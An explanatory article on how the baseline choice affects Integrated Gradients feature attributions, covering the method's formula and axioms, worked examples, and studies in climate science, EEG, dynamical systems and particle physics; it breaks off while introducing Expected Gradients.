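# Choosing the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and why high-dimensional and changing data make it hard

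## What is Integrated Gradients, and why does it need a baseline?

Integrated Gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's output for an input with its output for a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the parts of the original input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and a model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the most widely used method of its family. The user has to choose the baseline, because the formula doesn't determine it.

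### Models, gradients and attributions

Integrated Gradients treats a model as a function F that takes a list of n numbers, the features x₁ to xₙ, and returns one number. The features of a photograph are its pixel intensities, while those of a hospital record might be age, blood pressure and laboratory values. A classifier returns one number for each class, so the user picks a class and explains only its number. That number can be the class's probability or its logit, the raw score that the network computes before converting the scores of all classes into probabilities.

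A model's training examples come from a data distribution, which describes how likely each kind of input is. But F returns a number for any list of n numbers, including lists that no camera or hospital would ever produce. Training does little to constrain F's output on such lists, and a baseline can easily be one of them.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number, called its attribution, that represents its share of the model's output. This number can be negative if the feature lowered the output. For a linear model, the usual practice is to multiply each feature's value by its coefficient. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, and the closest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Unlike a linear model's gradient, a neural network's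 gradient varies from point to point, so the gradient at the input describes only the effect of very small changes to that input.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can mislead with a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument when the argument is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the whole increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and an attribution that relies on it is also 0.

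The outputs of large networks flatten in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, for a series of blends between a baseline image and a photograph. The score of the correct class rises over the first, faint blends and then levels off, barely changing as the blends approach the full photograph. The gradients that explain the prediction are therefore found at the early blends, far from the input.

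Comparing the input with another input avoids this problem, and it also fits how people assign causes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly imagine what would have happened without it. A feature can't simply be left out of a neural network's input, because F requires all n numbers to produce an output, so the baseline represents the feature's absence. Most disagreement about baselines is about what it means for a feature to be absent, which researchers call missingness.

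### The formula

Write x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor is the difference between the feature's value in the input and its value in the baseline. If the two values are equal, the attribution is zero, however strongly the model depends on that feature.

The second factor, the integral, is the average of the partial derivative for feature i along the straight-line path from the baseline to the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along this path. At each α, every feature has covered the same fraction of the distance from its baseline value to its input value. The plain gradient method uses the partial derivative only at the input.

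In the one-feature example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

That the attribution matched the rise is no accident of the example. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

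The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 as g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum on the right term by term gives one attribution per feature. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

The 2017 paper's conditions for this are slightly too weak, requiring only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The corrected proof requires that F be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that F be differentiable at almost every point of the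 path itself. The second requirement can fail even for a simple function such as F = max(x₁, x₂). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where neither partial derivative exists.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but the choice of baseline can change how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), both features increase together and each receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Both sets of attributions sum to 1 because the output is 0 at either baseline and 1 at the input.

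### Computing it

For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the path:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

Each step of the sum that approximates the integral requires one gradient computation, which standard software provides, and the network needs no changes. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The paper's translation system was more strongly nonlinear and needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

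Completeness lets the user check whether m, the number of steps, is large enough. The user adds up the attributions, compares the total with F(x) − F(x′), and raises m if the two are far apart. In the one-feature example, where the true value is 1, one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. There is no agreed threshold for "far apart", but Sturmfels and colleagues, who used 500 points, suggest judging the gap against the size of the output. The check only tests the numerical approximation, so a badly chosen baseline will also pass with enough steps.

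### The axioms, and what they leave open

The 2017 paper defended the method mainly by axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. Its authors had concluded that experiments could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the side effects of tampering with the input. Besides completeness they listed these:

- Sensitivity(a): if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails here, as the ReLU example shows.
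- Sensitivity(b), also known as the dummy axiom: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their developers built them.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

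Both the formula and the axioms have a longer history in economics. Suppose that F(x) is the cost of a project that serves several participants, and xᵢ is how much participant i demands. A rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 charges each participant their demand multiplied by the average marginal cost of serving them, as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final size. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with x′ = 0. Zero is a natural baseline in cost sharing because it means that nobody demands anything, which costs nothing. When the input to a neural network is an image, a pixel value of zero is a colour, so it does not automatically represent absence.

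Other rules from the same literature divide the total differently. The Shapley value switches features from their baseline to their input values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over all possible orders. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

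They nevertheless made two claims of uniqueness, and later work has corrected both. The first was that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to input, straight or not, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness together. They based this claim on a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. His theorem also covers only methods that use a monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction, or an average over such paths. Once negative attributions are allowed, methods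 whose paths do reverse direction also satisfy the four axioms, so the claim is false when read in Friedman's terms.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this class.

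The second claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They called their construction artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored uniqueness by adding an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on a feature's units. Among monotone path methods, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies this axiom and preserves symmetry. The same paper gives three more sets of axioms that uniquely identify Integrated Gradients without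 assuming a path in advance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

The case for the straight line is now stronger than it was in 2017, but these theorems don't help anyone choose a baseline, because they all take x′ as given. The axioms hold whether the baseline is a black image, random noise or a photograph of something else. Affine scale invariance also shows that a default such as "all zeros" means little by itself. When a user changes a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the axiom guarantees the same attributions only if the baseline is converted too. Someone who enters 0 in both versions of the model is comparing the input with two different temperatures, and will generally get two different explanations.

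### What the 2017 paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore dealt with the baseline separately, in a paragraph of practical advice. They believed that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, and they recommended that developers first check that the baseline's score is near zero. If F(x′) is close to 0, the attributions add up to roughly F(x), so a reader can treat them as shares of the output without keeping the comparison in mind. More than one baseline can meet this condition, as in the x₁x₂ example, where both baselines score exactly 0.

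A low score also doesn't show that an input is empty. Adding a tiny, carefully computed disturbance to a photograph of a microscope can produce an adversarial example, an image to which the network gives an elephant score of zero. This image would pass the first check as a baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, but the attributions could then reflect the microscope and the disturbance as well as the elephant. The paper's advice rules out baselines of this kind.

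"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also calls for a baseline with "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reveal features of the input and not of the baseline. It proposes a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The paper notes that an image of random noise contains no objects either, but favours black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. That is a reason about presentation, not about what absence means. A developer can verify a near-zero score by running the model once, but the paper offers no comparable test for the absence of signal, so the developer has to decide what would count as signal in their data.

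## How does the choice of baseline change the attributions?

Developers who disagree about what counts as signal will choose different baselines for the same input. The baseline determines both the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula and the starting point of the path. A different distance can change an attribution's size or sign, or reduce it to zero. A different path can also move credit from one feature to another. Functions of one or two features can show all these effects exactly.

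### Sign and size

In a linear model with output Σ wᵢxᵢ, the partial derivative for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so its attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) whatever the path. For the same model and input, a feature with w = 1 and x = 5 has an attribution of +5 with a baseline of 0 and −3 with a baseline of 8. The second attribution is negative because 5 is below 8, even though raising the feature would still raise the output.

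The baseline can also change the order of the features. Suppose two features both have a coefficient of 1, and their values are 5 and 3. Their attributions are 5 and 3 with the baseline (0, 0), but 1 and 3 with the baseline (4, 0), so the first feature goes from having the larger attribution to having the smaller one.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the usual attribution rule for linear models, coefficient times value, assumes a baseline of zero. They conclude that even for linear models, attribution is an "ill-defined task" without a baseline.

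Their own experiment shows how large the effect can be in a neural network. They took maps of annual surface temperature, each with 10,512 grid points, from 80 runs of a climate model, then trained a network on 70 of the runs and tested it on the other 10. Given a map from one run, the network had to estimate the global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. To do this it had to pick out the warming due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, and ignore the natural variation of a single run. For one run's map of the year 2022 its output was 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one output with four baselines:

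| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C |

Completeness determines the totals in the last column, but the geographical pattern also changed. With the all-zeros baseline, most of the credit went to the belt between 55°S and 55°N, and the Himalayas were not a strong factor. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas were among the most important regions, and many parts of the deep tropics were no longer important. Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, an attribution method based on the Shapley value, and got almost identical maps whenever the two methods shared a baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method.

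### Features that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the danger with a model of patients' risk. Suppose the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. If the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high-risk prediction, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal.

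The same article has an interactive demonstration in which the reader picks a colour from a photograph and sees the attributions for a baseline image filled with that colour. Pixels of the chosen colour are never highlighted, even where they are part of the main object. With a black baseline, for instance, the black parts of a killer whale are not highlighted. Choosing another constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

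This behaviour is partly intended, because an absent feature should not receive credit. But 0 can mark either an absent feature or an actual reading of 0. An attribution of zero can therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature is at its baseline value. Using a second baseline can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. A feature that the model ignores gets zero with every baseline, so a single nonzero attribution proves that the model uses it.

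Preprocessing can change which feature values get zero attribution without anyone noticing. Developers often standardise their data, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 stands for the average value. In the hospital example, an all-zeros baseline would then represent a patient with average readings. The patient with the fatal blood sugar level would be far from the baseline, and blood sugar would get zero attribution for patients whose level is average. That is reasonable if the user wants to know what makes a patient unusual.

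### Credit for interactions

If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), then feature i's attribution is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), so the only baseline value that affects it is the feature's own. When features interact, a feature's attribution also depends on the baseline values of the features it interacts with.

Take F = x₁x₂ again, now at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The partial derivative for x₁ is x₂, and the partial derivative for x₂ is x₁. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ moves from 1 to 2 while x₂ moves from 0 to 3. The average of x₂ along the path is 1.5 and x₁ covers a distance of 1, so x₁ gets 1.5. The average of x₁ is also 1.5 and x₂ covers a distance of 3, so x₂ gets 4.5. The same calculation for other baselines gives:

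| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 |

The attribution of x₂ rises from 3 to 9 because the baseline value of x₁ changes, even though the baseline value of x₂ is 0 in every row.

A result from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explains the pattern. When the function is written in terms of each feature's distance from the baseline, it becomes a sum of products such as (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂). Integrated Gradients divides each product among its features in proportion to their exponents. In (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), for example, x₁ gets 100/101 of the value, whereas the Shapley value would give each feature half.

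For the baseline (1, 0), the rewritten function is x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)x₂ + x₂. At (2, 3), both terms equal 3. The features share the first term equally and x₂ gets all of the second, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 4.5. For the baseline (0, 0), the only term is the shared one, which equals 6, so each feature gets 3. The choice of baseline determines how much of the output counts as a joint effect and how much as the effect of x₂ alone.

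All four baselines pass the 2017 paper's check that the score should be near zero, and all four sets of attributions add up to 6. A zero score at the baseline therefore doesn't determine the attributions, or even the sign of x₁'s attribution in this example.

### What happens in trained networks

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used Lorenz-63, a system whose equations they knew, to test how the baseline changes the attributions. Edward Lorenz published this much simplified model of fluid convection in 1963. Three variables, x, y and z, describe its state, which traces a butterfly-shaped figure over time, circling in one lobe for a while before crossing to the other. Near the region between the lobes, a tiny change in x or y can determine which lobe the state enters next.

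Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then ran Integrated Gradients on thousands of states. For each state, they scored the importance of each input variable by summing its absolute attributions over the three forecast variables.

With the system's mean state as the baseline, y was the most important variable overall, and the importance maps were roughly symmetrical between the two lobes. All three variables seemed unimportant near the centre of the butterfly, even though the plain gradients are largest there, as expected in a region where small changes matter most. The attributions are small there because the mean state is also at the centre, so nearby states differ little from the baseline.

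Higgs and colleagues then moved the baseline to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe. The symmetry disappeared, with importance falling almost to zero for states near the new baseline and growing towards the central region and the right lobe. They published this comparison as maps and did not rank the variables again, but they warn that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the chosen baseline. They write that "neither picture is wrong", since the network and the method are the same in both.

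Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found that attributions were much less sensitive to the baseline. They used electroencephalograms (EEG), which record the brain's electrical activity, from 70 people with major depression and 70 healthy people. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, each with 7,600 features (19 channels of 400 time points). They split the participants into five groups and trained five classifiers, testing each on the group left out of its training. The classifiers' average accuracy was 91%.

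Šarčević and Frid computed Integrated Gradients with 100 steps for 4,000 correctly classified test windows. They used a baseline of all zeros and a baseline of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They compared the resulting channel rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. They also compared the top channels using the Jaccard index, which is the number of channels that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in either. They report that tau was "consistently high" in all five groups and that the Jaccard index for the top one, three and five channels varied little. They plot both measures without stating the values, so the strength of the agreement is hard to judge.

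This design also made agreement more likely. Šarčević and Frid had standardised each channel, so zero was the channel's average. If they generated the noise from the standardised data, it fluctuated around that same average, and the two baselines were much closer to each other than the two in the Lorenz experiment. They also averaged absolute attributions over time and then over people, which left one number for each of the 19 channels. Taking absolute values removes any change of sign, and averaging hides changes at particular moments. It is also unclear which second baseline they used, because they call it "subject-specific" when reporting the results but describe a noise baseline in the methods. The study suggests that a coarse ranking of channels can survive a modest change of baseline, but it provides little evidence about the 7,600 individual attributions.

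### A defect, or a different question?

Some researchers see this sensitivity as a fault to fix. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) list earlier studies in which different baselines gave different attributions, and argue that this limits the use of such methods in critical fields. Their main worry is the sign of the attributions. Suppose a network separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, and one feature is the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A doctor would want the sign of that feature's attribution to show whether a larger volume points towards health or disease.

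In Morasso and colleagues' synthetic data, a baseline inside the data, on the network's decision boundary between the classes, gave only positive attributions, while a baseline outside the data gave both positive and negative ones. They count the mixed signs against the outside baseline. But the sign also changes with the baseline in the linear example, where nothing has gone wrong, so mixed signs aren't enough to show that a baseline is faulty.

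Designers of new methods also often treat sensitivity to the baseline as a defect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, presents as an advantage that its method's benchmark scores vary less across three baselines than those of Integrated Gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the effects of twelve baselines depend on the image network.

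Mamalakis and colleagues argue that attributions should differ between baselines, because each baseline is used to answer a different question. In their climate experiment, the 1850–1880 baseline shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century, and the 2070–2100 baseline shows which regions made it cooler than the end of this century. Higgs and colleagues agree, and add that the baseline for a weather model could reasonably be a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another simulation.

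There is some evidence that attributions computed with different baselines measure different things. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a model of a fly's visual system and estimates how much each connection matters. It treats replacing a connection with zero, with an average or with a counterfactual value as "distinct causal questions". It compares its estimates with the directly measured effects of replacing connections with an average. Estimates designed for that replacement had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, compared with 0.126 for estimates designed for replacement with zero. These figures show how poorly estimates designed for one replacement can match the effects of another, although they come from attribution patching, a related method that takes less compute than Integrated Gradients because it uses the gradient at a single point.

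The linear case supports this second view. The formula w(x − x′) needs a baseline, x′, so a method that doesn't require the user to choose one has a baseline built in. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, in effect always uses a baseline of zero.

Some baselines are poor choices, even though each one corresponds to a different question. The all-zeros map in the climate experiment resembles nothing in the network's training data. The resulting explanation was, in effect, that the tropics and subtropics are too warm for the globe to average 0 °C, which few climate scientists would need to ask about. Someone who picks a baseline because it is the software's default may likewise get an explanation of something they didn't need explained.

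Readers need to know the baseline itself, not just the output there, because baselines with the same output can give different attributions. Mamalakis and colleagues phrase their question in terms of outputs, asking why the network predicted 15.4 °C as opposed to 14.1 °C. In the product example, all four baselines fit the question "why 6 as opposed to 0?", but they give four different sets of attributions.

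If several inputs leave a classifier equally undecided, the developer still has to choose one as the baseline, and the attributions may depend on that choice. This also weakens a concession by Mamalakis and colleagues, who think one uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier because the classes already supply the contrast.

Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, yet Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscientists who used attribution methods typically didn't discuss it. The reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey lists the reference ("Compared to what?") as one of five choices that define an attribution method.

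### Is completeness worth having?

A more basic objection is that users may not need a baseline if they don't need completeness, which means that attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

*Interpretability*, a blog post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends Integrated Gradients as a "decent" way to measure how strongly features inside a network affect one another, but admits that Apollo has no principled way to choose the baseline. One commenter objected, without much confidence, that they saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want". The commenter thought that no sensible method can achieve completeness, and that the same is true of dividing up credit in general, for instance in decision-making.

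The reply was that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that unbounded numbers can hardly be called attributions, though its author was open to counterarguments. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a related argument that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of 3 represents 3 units of the change in output between baseline and input, whereas a gradient has no such interpretation.

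However, completeness fixes the total but doesn't limit the individual attributions. In the product example, the baseline (100, 0) also has an output of 0, but it gives x₁ an attribution of −147 and x₂ one of 153, which still add up to 6.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalized the doubt about completeness as a theorem. They considered a user who wants to know how a small change in a feature from its current value would affect the output. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help.

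Integrated Gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 5. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 5. The second's rises from 0 to 7 when the feature reaches 4, then falls, and is still falling when it passes through 5 at the input. By completeness, the attribution must equal the change in output between baseline and input, so it is 5 in both models. But a small increase in the feature from 5 raises the first output and lowers the second.

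Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Their proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about and that the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of reasonable size. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attributions has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues blame both completeness and the dependence on a baseline that may be far from the input.

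The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't imply that attributions are misleading for every network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They recommend the plain gradient for very small changes to a feature, and running the model repeatedly with the feature changed for larger ones.

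The value of completeness depends on what the user wants to know. A climate scientist who wants to divide 1.3 °C of warming among regions needs attributions that add up to 1.3 °C and a baseline that defines that warming. The loan applicant doesn't need a baseline or attributions that add up to a total, and would learn more from seeing what the model would output if their credit score were higher.

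## Which inputs are used as baselines, and what does each assume?

The climate scientist's question supplies its own baseline, but many users have no particular comparison in mind and choose from a small stock of standard inputs. Most of these come from image classification, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several of them. Each one represents a different idea of what it means for a feature to be absent:

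| Baseline | How to build it | What an absent feature looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | Set every feature to 0 | It has the value 0 |
| Constant colour | Fill the image with one colour | It has that colour |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the end of the valid range that is farther from its value | It has the most different value possible |
| Blurred input | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours | It has lost its fine detail |
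| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the valid range | It could have any value, all equally likely |
| Gaussian noise | Add normally distributed noise to each pixel | Its value is known only roughly |
| Feature mean | Average each feature over the data | It has its typical value |

### Zeros and constant colours

People use all zeros as the baseline for many kinds of data, but the reason zero should mean "absent" depends on the data. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word, although no real word has it. In their translation system, they set the word vectors to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence, which could get no attribution because they were the same in the baseline and the input.

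A black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels, and it is also an implausible image to compare a photograph with. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks.

A constant-colour baseline can also take its colour from the photograph itself. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes two such baselines. One uses the photograph's median value in each colour channel, and the other uses the average colour of four small patches in its corners. Using the corners makes sense if they show background, but any part of the object with the same colour as the background will then get no credit.

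### Baselines built from the input

The maximum-distance baseline moves each pixel to the end of the intensity range farther from its original value, so no pixel matches the input. If intensities run from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.3 moves to 1 and a pixel of 0.8 moves to 0, so every pixel changes by at least half the range. The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, in which a dark whale against a pale sky becomes a white whale against a black sky. Because the whale's shape is still visible, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* concludes that this baseline doesn't really represent missingness.

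A blurred copy of the input is an intuitive baseline because people also see less in a blurred photograph. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so most of the credit goes to edges and textures. A uniformly yellow bird may get little credit for its yellow feathers, even if the network relies on their colour. The user must also choose the blur's width. If the blur is very narrow, the baseline is almost identical to the input, which leaves almost no difference in output to explain. A very wide blur turns the image into a single colour, so pixels close to that colour get little credit, as they would with any constant baseline.

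Gaussian noise added to the input has a similar setting, its standard deviation. The object stays visible when the standard deviation is small, and the baseline approaches uniform noise when it is large and the noise is truncated to the valid range. For EEG, Šarčević and Frid instead used a Gaussian baseline centred on the mean of the training data. They chose it because it keeps the general statistics of EEG recordings while destroying the patterns in time. If a paper reports only "a Gaussian baseline", the term could mean a noisy copy of the input or noise that resembles an average recording.

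### Random noise and averages

A uniform noise image contains no object, but some of its pixels happen to be close in value to those in the photograph, and those pixels get almost no credit. A new noise sample affects different pixels, so part of the attribution map depends on which sample was drawn. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* adds that noise is as much an outlier as a black image, because the network wasn't trained on anything like it.

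The feature mean is a common baseline in the sciences. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026), for example, uses each weather variable's climatological mean. The mean depends on which data are averaged. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) averages over the samples being explained, so the explanation of one image depends on which others are in the batch.

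A mean baseline can also be an input that never occurs. If 30% of patients smoke and a feature records smoking as 0 or 1, the mean patient has a smoking value of 0.3. Higgs and colleagues warn that high-dimensional systems often have mean states they never reach, and that these may cause problems for a model trained on real states.

### A baseline from particle physics

A user with a specific question can do better than these defaults. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats the baseline as a way to set the context of an explanation. For example, someone refused a loan can get a high school diploma but can't become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution because the two values match. This is an advantage here, since the explanation then covers only features that the applicant could change.

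Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, worked out a baseline for a search for new particles in the debris of proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks (the signal) and ten known processes that leave similar debris (the background). They then trained a small network to separate signal from background, using half of about a million simulated collisions. Its inputs were physical quantities, such as the momenta of the detected particles, the angles between them and the combined masses of groups of them.

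Bardhan and colleagues require the baseline to come from the data distribution and to be physically intuitive. They object to the zero vector for three reasons. Some features can't take the value 0. For others, 0 is informative. For example, if a rotation angle ranges from −π to π, an angle of 0 describes a specific arrangement rather than a missing angle. Finally, a vector of zeros generally doesn't correspond to any physical object.

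A background collision meets both requirements and fits the physicists' question of what makes a signal event differ from the background. But a single background event could share a feature value with the signal, and that feature would get too little credit. Bardhan and colleagues therefore drew about 20 events from each of the ten processes and averaged the attributions over all 200 baselines. They repeated this for 5,000 signal events. They weighted the processes equally in one version and in proportion to how often each occurs at the collider in another.

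The total transverse momentum of the detected particles, which is much higher in signal events, ranked first with all three baselines. Bardhan and colleagues also expected the momentum of the detected lepton (an electron or a similar particle) and the missing energy to rank high, but neither was near the top with the zero vector. The masses of individual jets, which are sprays of particles, ranked in the top five with both the zero vector and the equally weighted background, even though they hardly separate signal from background. They ranked much lower with the realistically weighted background.

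To compare the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues trained new networks on only the k highest-ranked features. Both background baselines gave better accuracy and sensitivity to the signal than the zero vector until k reached about 15. Performance levelled off at around 12 features, and the two background versions differed little. They also removed features from the original network but found no clear pattern, probably because many features overlap.

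Retraining shows which ranking picks out features that are useful for the task, but not which features the original network relied on, since a new network can learn to use a feature that the old one ignored. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the background baseline is useful for selecting features, and weaker evidence that it explains the original network better. The physical argument against the zero vector holds regardless of the experiment.

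Each of the 200 background baselines is a plausible collision, but the blends on the straight-line path from a baseline to the input may not be. The mass of a group of particles is not a linear function of their momenta, so halfway between two collisions the mass can be inconsistent with the momenta.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned this kind of averaging into a general method called Expected Gradients. It replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution D, a probability distribution that supplies baselines. Write IGᵢ(x, x′) for the attribution of feature i with baseline x′, and p_D for the density of D. The definition is then

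EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p_D(x′) dx′

The integral over x′ is an expected value over baselines. IGᵢ itself contains an integral over α from 0 to 1. Integrating over an interval of length 1 gives the same result as taking the expected value for an α drawn uniformly from that interval. The two averages therefore merge into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

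To estimate this, the user draws k pairs of a baseline and a position on its path, computes one gradient for each pair, and averages:

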